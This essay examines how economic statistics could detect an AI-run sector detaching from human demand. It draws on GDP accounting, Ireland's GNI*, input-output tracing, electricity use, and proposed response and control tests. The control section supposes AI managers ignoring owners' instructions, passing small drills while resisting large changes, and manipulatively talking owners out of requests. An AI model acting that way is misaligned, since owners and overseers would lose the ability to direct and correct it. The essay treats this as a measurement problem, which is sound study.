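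SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could substantially help with or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in labor. It stresses that this estimate measures work exposed to AI, not output missing from official statistics. The firm sells subscriptions to the data behind the estimate, so it benefits if investors believe official statistics are missing something large.

### What statisticians don't collect

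Coyle and Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, welcome the 2025 edition of the SNA, which lists AI as a separate type of software. But they find that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy. Business surveys usually combine AI with other software, and adoption surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on it. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), summarising work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, likewise say AI is difficult to measure because it is hard to decide what counts as AI production and to find data on it.

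Better data on purchases would still miss some changes in how work is done and who does it. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. A table of what industries bought from each other during the Industrial Revolution would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the arrival of factories. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a drug company might buy as much legal advice as before while AI agents took over both the advising and the buying, and the table would look the same.

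They also point out that statisticians value software and designs that a firm makes for its own use at either their market price or what they cost to make. AI can produce some of these for almost nothing. If 100 of the merged AI company's 200 in capital goods were software that now cost it only 5 to write, valuing that software at cost would cut GDP from 250 to 155. GDP would stay at 250 only if statisticians kept using the price the software would have sold for, which is hard to know once nobody sells any.

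Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting new kinds of data, including registers of AI businesses, audits of how work gets done and surveys of how people spend their working time. These data might show who carries out a task, which GDP was not designed to measure.

### What the accounts show now

The accounts already show heavy investment in AI, but it has added less to US GDP than its size would suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, and estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

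Most of the difference comes from imports. Furman counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and Furman assumes that 75% of it goes on imports. An imported server adds to investment, but the accounts subtract the same amount as an import because the server wasn't made in the United States. This cancels out about 1 percentage point of the 1.3. The accompanying stock market boom encourages people to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%. Furman used only the Federal Reserve's economic model and left out productivity gains.

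Figures from Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) are consistent with this. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison leaves out data center construction, which is mostly domestic.

AI can take up a lot of resources even if its effect on US GDP is small. Imports are subtracted when calculating US GDP, but a server assembled in Mexico adds to Mexico's GDP, so the subtraction cancels out when the two countries' GDPs are added together. Furman also finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on building factories fell 22% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. AI may have drawn some of those resources away, partly by pushing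 up interest rates, but these figures alone don't establish that.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. It also finds that most firms use AI very little or not at all, so there is less sign of a change in how other companies work.

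### Money that goes in a circle

AI companies increasingly rely on outside financing to pay for this investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, surpass the five companies' combined cash from operations. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest data center operators to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

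Financing is circular when a supplier provides the money its customer uses to buy its products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales that it funded itself. Real arrangements can be partly circular. The Bank of Italy economists note that Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. Both labs also have paying customers.

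The circle inflates GDP less than it might seem to. Buying a stake in a company isn't production, so the $10 billion investment doesn't count. If the lab is training a model, the rent counts once, and it paid for computing that took place. But the circle distorts the evidence of demand, because the cloud company's sales look as if they came from an independent customer.

Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots could continue without anyone outside it. This arrangement may resemble his, but the cloud company and the lab have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Investors cover those costs because they expect people and ordinary businesses to buy a lot of AI later. If those customers don't appear, the investors will stop, and the cloud company could lose the lab as a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time. The Bank reports that investors have repeatedly changed their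 minds about what AI companies will earn, which suggests that the sector still depends on outside buyers.

An economy that no longer needed people would be much harder to hurt in this way. It might also have no circular financing, since a single company could use its own profits to build machines for itself.

### How Ireland's GDP grew by 26%

Statisticians have already dealt with an economy whose official size was a poor guide to how its residents were doing. In July 2016, Ireland's statistics office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, revising its earlier estimate of 7.8%. The Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) called such an increase unprecedented among OECD economies. Personal consumption had risen by only 4.5% and employment by 2.6%. According to an answer in the Oireachtas (2016), Ireland's parliament, the exceptional factors behind the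 growth had "little, if any, impact" on the country's actual output and income.

The figures were calculated correctly, and the EU's statistics office confirmed that they followed international rules. The Economic Statistics Review Group (2016), which Ireland's statistics office set up to find a better measure, explained that multinationals had moved entire balance sheets to Ireland. The assets were mostly intellectual property, such as patents, and added €300 billion to the country's capital stock.

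Suppose an Irish subsidiary of a foreign company owns a drug patent. It pays a factory abroad 20 to make pills and sells them abroad for 100. The accounts record an Irish export of 100 and an import of 20, so Irish GDP rises by 80, even if the pills never enter Ireland.

Economists had long preferred gross national income (GNI) for Ireland because it excludes profits that belong to foreign owners. But companies calculate profit after depreciation. If a foreign-owned company earns 80 a year from a patent that loses 50 in value each year, its profit is 30, ignoring tax, and GNI excludes only that 30. The other 50 stays in GNI, although no Irish resident receives it.

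The review group therefore proposed modified gross national income, or GNI*, which the statistics office first published in July 2017. It removes three things from GNI:

- **Depreciation on intellectual property.** This covers patents and similar assets that companies have moved to Ireland, along with research they have bought from abroad.
- **Depreciation on leased aircraft.** Leasing companies based in Ireland own large fleets, but most of the planes operate elsewhere.
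- **Income of redomiciled companies.** These companies have moved their headquarters to Ireland but have mostly foreign shareholders. Until they pay a dividend, their profits count as Irish income.

The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from the Central Statistics Office's *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices*, and those for 2025 from its *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

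| € billion, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNI | 164.5 | 202.0 | 430.0 |
| Less depreciation on intellectual property | 5.1 | 30.1 | 69.4 |
| Less depreciation on leased aircraft | 3.8 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Less income of redomiciled companies | 6.9 | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| GNI* | 148.7 | 162.7 | 334.0 |

In 2015, Ireland's GNI rose by 23% and its GNI* by 9%. In 2025, GNI* was still only 55.4% of GDP, which was €602.4 billion. After adjusting for inflation, GNI* grew by 4.7% that year, more slowly than GDP (8.0%) but faster than GNI (0.9%).

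GNI* is also imperfect. In the series that the office published in 2019, it fell by 0.4% after inflation in 2015, even though employment was clearly rising. It is still a much better guide to Irish residents' income than the GDP growth figure of 26.3%.

### What an AI version would have to remove

GNI* would make no adjustment for an AI sector that residents owned, because it only separates residents' income from foreigners' income. Residents could own the whole sector and still have no control over it. An equivalent measure for AI would have to separate income that people can use or direct from income that only keeps the sector going.

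Depreciation would be the easier part to remove. In the 1,000-unit example, subtracting the 120 that replaces old machines reduces GDP from 250 to 130. Of that 130, households consume 50 and AI firms reinvest 80. If shareholders could have taken the 80 as dividends, it is their income and should stay in. If they couldn't, only the 50 reaches people in a form they can use. The adjusted figure could be 130 or 50, and no one could tell which from the accounts alone.

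The Irish review group faced a similar choice over profits that redomiciled companies kept. It reasoned that keeping profits instead of paying a dividend only changes when the owners receive their money, so the choice shouldn't affect a country's measured income. That is reasonable for ordinary companies, but it assumes that the owners will eventually be paid, which would be in doubt with an AI sector. Removing all reinvested profit would remove too much, because some of the new machines might later make things for households. Statisticians would have to trace output to its final users to know how much to remove.

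Statisticians would also need to decide which firms belonged to the AI sector. Even foreign ownership is hard to identify. The review group found that foreign firms' share of Ireland's value added in 2014 was 24.0% using data from the unit that monitors the largest companies, but 32.9% once statisticians added tax, balance of payments and business register data. No comparable register records whether AI runs a firm. Confidentiality could also limit what statisticians publish, since Ireland's statistics office withholds some details that might reveal individual companies' affairs, and a few very large companies dominate AI too.

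Ireland's adjustments only subtract, but an AI version would also have to add the useful work that falls out of GDP when families and governments stop paying for it. Otherwise it would make people look poorer than they were. Irish statisticians also had the advantage of a sudden, visible jump. If consumption's share of GDP fell from 80% to 20% over sixty years, the drop would average one percentage point a year, and in most years nobody would have an obvious reason to set up a review.

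## Tests that could show whether the shift is happening

Statisticians would have more reason to set up a review if some measure could detect the shift before household consumption had fallen very far. A detached AI sector would presumably trade a lot, but a high volume of trade between AIs would not show that the sector was detached. Professionals do nearly all the trading in the currency market, for example, and that market still matters a great deal to everyone else.

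According to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, currency trading averaged $9.6 trillion a day that month. Dealers trading with each other accounted for 46% of it and other financial institutions for 50%. Customers outside finance accounted for only 5%, down from 7% in 2019. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

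One order from such a customer can set off several trades. Suppose a Danish furniture maker expects a payment of $1 million in three months, and agrees today to sell those dollars to its bank at a fixed rate. The bank doesn't want to bet on the dollar, so it sells the dollars to a second bank, which sells them to a hedge fund. Turnover is $3 million, and the furniture maker's share is a third. More links would shrink that share without changing what the market does for the furniture maker. In the survey, trades that play no part in setting prices made up about $1.2 trillion a day. They were mostly trades that automatically follow a customer's order and move the risk to another desk.

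The 5% also leaves out some of the people who depend on the market. Large companies may trade through their own finance arms, which BIS counts as financial institutions. Institutional investors, many of which manage ordinary people's savings, account for another 13% of turnover. Exchange rates also affect what people pay for imported fuel and food, even if they have never bought foreign currency. Some of the trading is speculation, though, and the survey data aren't enough to tell how much would continue if all these people left.

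Households make 5% of purchases in the 1,000-unit example too, and we can infer just as little from that figure about whom the AI sector serves. The x402 payments that Hodge found over about sixteen months add up to what currency markets trade in roughly half a second. That low volume doesn't rule out the shift, because a company whose AI departments never bill each other would add nothing to any payment count.

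Four other tests address the question more directly. Statisticians could trace output to its final users, or track how much electricity, hardware and land AI takes. Researchers could measure how the AI sector and people respond to changes in each other, and owners could check whether their instructions move any resources. Tracing output is a standard method, and tracking resources follows Korinek's idea of absorption. The formulas below for response and control are new, and nobody has tried them on real data.

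### Tracing output to final users

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. Economists use them to work out how much production a final purchase requires, including inputs, inputs to those inputs, and so on. The basic equation is

x = Ax + f

- x is the list of industries' gross outputs.
- f is the list of final purchases from each industry.
- A is a table of input needs. Each entry is the amount of one industry's product that another industry uses per unit of its own output.

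Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1 in ordinary arithmetic. The Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, so it adds up all the rounds of inputs.

In the 1,000-unit example, AI firms use 750 units of inputs to produce 1,000 units of output. If every product needs the same mix of inputs, A is 0.75 and the inverse is 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4. Households buy 50 units, which take 37.5 units of inputs to make. Those inputs take another 28.1 units, and so on, for a total of 200. The 200 units of capital goods and the inputs behind them make up the other 800. Households therefore account for 20% of output when inputs are included, although they buy only 5% of it directly.

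The 20% would also stay the same after the merger that cut recorded sales to 600. Households' direct share would rise to 8.3%, but the inverse would fall to 2.4, so households would account for 120 of the 600, or 20%.

When every product needs the same inputs, this is households' share of final purchases, which can be found without the inverse. The method is more useful when products need different inputs. Suppose all 750 of the inputs are computing, and producing each unit of computing uses up 0.7 units of computing. A unit of household goods needs 0.5 units directly, while a unit of capital goods needs 1. The 50 units of household goods then need 25 units of computing directly and 83 in total. Adding the 50 and the 83, households account for only 133 of the 1,000.

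The method's main weakness is that it stops tracing at investment. It counts a new robot as a final purchase, even if the robot will make household goods for the next ten years. Statisticians could partly correct this by counting replacement machines as inputs. If 120 of the 200 in capital goods replaces old machines, and all production wears machines out equally, households' share rises from 20% to 38%. The remaining 62% is production for the sector's expansion, and this year's table can't show whom that expansion will serve.

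Coyle and Poquiz found gaps in purchase data, and no input-output table has a separate row for companies that AI runs. Statisticians could begin with the industries that build chips, servers and data centers, but that would mix companies under close human direction with any that had moved away from it.

### Tracking the resources AI takes

Money prices can make a large use of resources look small, so the second test counts physical quantities:

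AI's share of a resource = amount AI uses ÷ total amount used

The best data are on electricity use. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Use by AI-focused centers rose 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Its newer World Energy Outlook gives roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

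Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation, gives enough detail to estimate AI's part of the total. She projects that AI centers' use will triple by 2030, while conventional centers' use will rise by 40%. If a is AI centers' use in 2025, then

3a + 1.4(485 − a) = 950

which makes a about 170 TWh.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | about 170 TWh | about 510 TWh |
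| Conventional data centers | about 315 TWh | about 440 TWh |
| All data centers | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

The split between AI and conventional data centers is calculated from rounded growth rates and is not an IEA figure, and conventional centers probably run some AI too. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to changemakr.asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. AI centers would therefore account for about 0.6% of the total, and all data centers for 1.7%.

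These shares could rise quickly. The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). If they all ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 440 TWh, more than two and a half times the estimate for AI centers in 2025. Actual use would be lower, and companies may not finish all of them.

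Data on other resources are patchier. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, so some may compete with homes and other businesses for land and grid connections. Emissions also matter because they use up a limited carbon budget. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports an increase somewhat smaller than the projected growth in electricity use.

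AI's share of a resource can rise without leaving less for people. If electricity supply doubled from 100 to 200 units while AI's share rose from 1% to 30%, the amount left for everyone else would rise from 99 to 140. If supply stayed at 100, that amount would fall to 70. The test should therefore record how much is left for people as well as AI's share.

The test's main weakness is that electricity use doesn't show whether a data center is answering a patient's question or designing its own replacement. Kauf points out that today's data centers use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. If they did, most of the readers would have to be machines, but those machines might be working on something a person had asked for.

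Electricity use could also greatly understate growth in AI activity. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, although agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation.

### Measuring the response in both directions

An AI sector that depends on human customers should shrink when they buy less. That gives a simple measure:

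Response = percentage fall in the AI sector's output ÷ percentage fall in human purchases

In the earlier example where households halved their purchases, the response is 1 if AI firms cut their investment to match and 0 if they build more machines for themselves.

Researchers would need to find events that reduce human demand without affecting the AI sector in other ways. Suppose one country raises its tax on household AI services, and purchases there fall by 20%. If AI firms that supply the country then use 15% less computing power than similar firms elsewhere, the response is 0.75 (15% divided by 20%). Researchers would also need to trace where the spare computing power went. If households in another country used it, it would still be serving people, and the response to total human demand would be unclear.

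A recession would test the effect of a larger fall in human demand, but the results would be less reliable. Lenders cut back during recessions, so AI firms might invest less because they couldn't borrow, even if they had no interest in human customers. That would make their investment look more sensitive to human demand than it is. It could also look less sensitive than it is, because a firm that expects customers to return in two years may keep building. But small changes in demand might not show how firms would respond to a large one.

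Nobody has measured how strongly the AI buildout responds to customer demand, but it probably responds to some degree, because it relies on investors who expect paying customers. According to the IEA, model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Investors who are counting on that growth would probably pull back if it stopped.

The other direction is what people lose if the AI sector stops:

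Dependence = percentage fall in human consumption when the AI sector stops

If households consume 500 in total and buy 50 of it from the AI sector, their direct dependence is 10%. Their actual dependence would be higher if AI also ran the banks or the water supply, and lower if people could easily buy the same things elsewhere. Outages provide some evidence, but a measure of dependence means little unless it specifies how long the outage lasts. Shops can sell from stock during a one-day outage, so people may lose almost nothing. After a month the shelves might be empty, and after five years people might have rebuilt much of what they had lost.

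High dependence needn't be a problem by itself. People depend heavily on power stations, but power companies produce less when people use less electricity. An AI sector with high dependence and a response near zero would be much more dangerous, because people would need it but couldn't influence it by changing what they bought. If both were near zero, the sector would be more like a distant country that people seldom traded with, at least until it competed with them for land or energy.

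### Testing whether owners' instructions change anything

People could still steer such a sector as owners. A count of how often AI managers follow instructions would exaggerate that influence, because owners often ask for what the managers were going to do anyway. It is better to look only at cases where the two disagree:

Control = resources that moved as owners asked ÷ resources owners asked to move, where managers had planned otherwise

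Suppose owners give their AI managers 100 instructions in a year, and 80 match what the managers had already planned. If the managers carry out those 80 and 5 of the other 20, they have followed 85% of all instructions, but only a quarter of those they disagreed with. The share could be even lower when measured in money. If the 20 instructions asked the managers to move $2 billion, and the 5 they carried out involved $40 million, the owners controlled only 2% of the money in dispute.

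This test requires knowing what the managers would have done without the owners' instructions. A company could require managers to file a spending plan before owners say what they want, and a year later an auditor could compare the plan, the instructions and the results. Owners could also test managers by choosing a few modest changes at random and ordering them to make those changes. Random choice matters because owners may otherwise stop asking for changes they expect managers to refuse.

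*The Agentic Economy* proposes some useful data for these tests, including how often people override automated decisions and how often those decisions are reversed. But a low override rate could mean either that people are happy with what the AI does or that they have found objecting pointless. Filing the plans first would help to distinguish these explanations.

Persuasion is harder to detect, because if an AI manager talks owners out of a request before they make it, there is no disagreement to record. The owner who received a four-thousand-page analysis might not have cast the same vote the following year. Auditors could ask owners what they want before the owners see any advice, but a later change of mind wouldn't prove a loss of control, since good advice also changes minds. Somebody would have to check the advice to tell whether it was good or manipulative, and that may cost more than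 anyone will pay.

AI managers could also pass small drills and still resist a large change. Ten successful orders to move 1% of the budget would be some evidence, though not very strong, that owners could move 50%.

### Two economies with the same accounts

Suppose two economies each have the accounts from the 1,000-unit example. In both, 120 of the 200 units of capital goods replace old machines, and the other 80 add enough capacity to raise GDP from 250 to 270 next year.

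In the supplying economy, the new capacity makes household goods, so households consume 70 next year and investment stays at 200. In the reinvesting economy, households still consume 50 and investment rises to 220. Assume also that both economies use the same amount of electricity and hardware this year, and that the supplying economy's firms would cut investment if households bought less.

| Test | Supplying economy | Reinvesting economy | Separates them this year? |
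|---|---|---|---|
| Household share of output, by tracing | 20% (26% next year) | 20% (19% next year) | No |
| AI's use of electricity and hardware | Same | Same | No |
| Fall in output if households halve their purchases | 50% | 0% | Yes, if researchers can observe such a fall |
| Household consumption lost if the sector stops | 50 | 50 | No |
| Owners' control | Could be high or low | Could be high or low | Not necessarily |

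Tracing can tell the economies apart only after the new machines start work. The delay is a year here, but if the supplying economy had to build mines, then factories, and then the machines that make household goods, it could look like the reinvesting economy for a decade. Statisticians might get an earlier sign by recording which industry each new machine goes to, but this would help much less if the machines went to mines than if they went straight to makers of household goods.

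The response test can separate them right away because it shows what the investment is for. Firms that build for households have a reason to stop building when households stop buying.

A separate test is whether owners can redirect the economy. Suppose the owners of the reinvesting economy ask for 20 units of investment to go to household goods instead. If all 20 move, the owners had been saving by choice and could consume more whenever they liked. If none move, the owners can't redirect the economy, even though its figures before the request were the same. The supplying economy could also fail this test if its managers served households well but ignored its owners. People there would be well off for as long as the managers kept serving them.

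Researchers would need both tests. A low response alone could mean either that owners are patient or that they are powerless. Even if owners have a lot of control, the output may not serve people who own nothing.

### Signs that others have proposed

In 2018, Korinek suggested several signs that would be consistent with the rise of artificially intelligent agents, including a falling labor share and rising prices for things those agents need, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley. He also expected the things machines absorb to get cheaper faster than the things people consume, and the high-tech sector to accumulate more and more resources.

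Of these tests, the labor share has the longest record. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that it has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, although the paper's figures are a few years old. A fall would show that production needed less human labor, but not that it had stopped serving people, because a robot-run farm that grows what townspeople order would have a labor share of zero.

Korinek's example of programmers is out of date, because AI now does much of their work. Memory chips and gas turbines are probably better examples today, since the IEA reports a shortage of memory chips and a 70% surge in gas turbine orders in 2025. AI can still get cheaper when its inputs are scarce. If the price of electricity doubled while the energy needed for a task fell by 90%, the electricity for that task would cost a fifth as much. Prices are also a slow way to tell whether data centers are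 serving families or each other, because memory gets scarcer in both cases. Electricity prices may not rise at all, because when a grid has spare capacity, extra demand can spread its fixed costs over more customers.

The evidence on accumulation is mixed. Five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, which fits what Korinek had in mind. But an earlier version of his list used a different sign, rising savings at technology companies, which he thought might represent income going to the machines instead of their owners. Those companies now need outside money to build data centers, which gives lenders and investors some influence over them, so this earlier sign currently points away from detachment.

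*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These measures address the question more directly, but AI's share of GDP could be very misleading. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, the share of income that pays for AI services eventually tends to zero. AI could then do almost all the work and make almost all the decisions while its measured share of GDP fell.

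Counting decisions avoids that problem, but a director who signs whatever AI recommends would make every decision look human. Unsupervised spending is easier to define, though only a small part of it is visible so far, in payment systems such as x402. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves to future research the question of at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. Without an answer, a government could watch all three numbers rise for years and not know when to act.

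The indicators in *The Agentic Economy* come mostly from existing statistics, so they already have values. The article distinguishes using AI as a tool, building it into a firm's regular processes, and delegating economic action to it. It acknowledges that adoption surveys mainly measure tool use and only partly measure the other two, and that comparable worldwide data on delegation and human override don't exist yet.

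| Indicator | Latest figure given | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share of US GDP | About 60% | Could fall while people still direct production |
| Consumer spending in the United States | About 70% of GDP | Could fall because owners choose to save |
| EU firms using AI | 20.0% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 | Includes firms that use AI only as a tool |
| Firms using AI in OECD countries with data | 20.2% in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023 | Same |
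| Corporate investment in AI | $252.3 billion in 2024 | Could be for human customers |
| Industrial robots in operation | 4.66 million in 2024 | Most follow fixed programs |

The consumption figure, which comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, would probably be the most useful, because it would fall if the economy reinvested more and more in its own growth. The adoption figures could reach 100% without any detachment, for example if every firm used AI to answer customer emails. They could also miss detachment completely, because the surveys measure the percentage of firms that use AI, and an AI sector that used a third of the world's electricity might consist of a few dozen companies.
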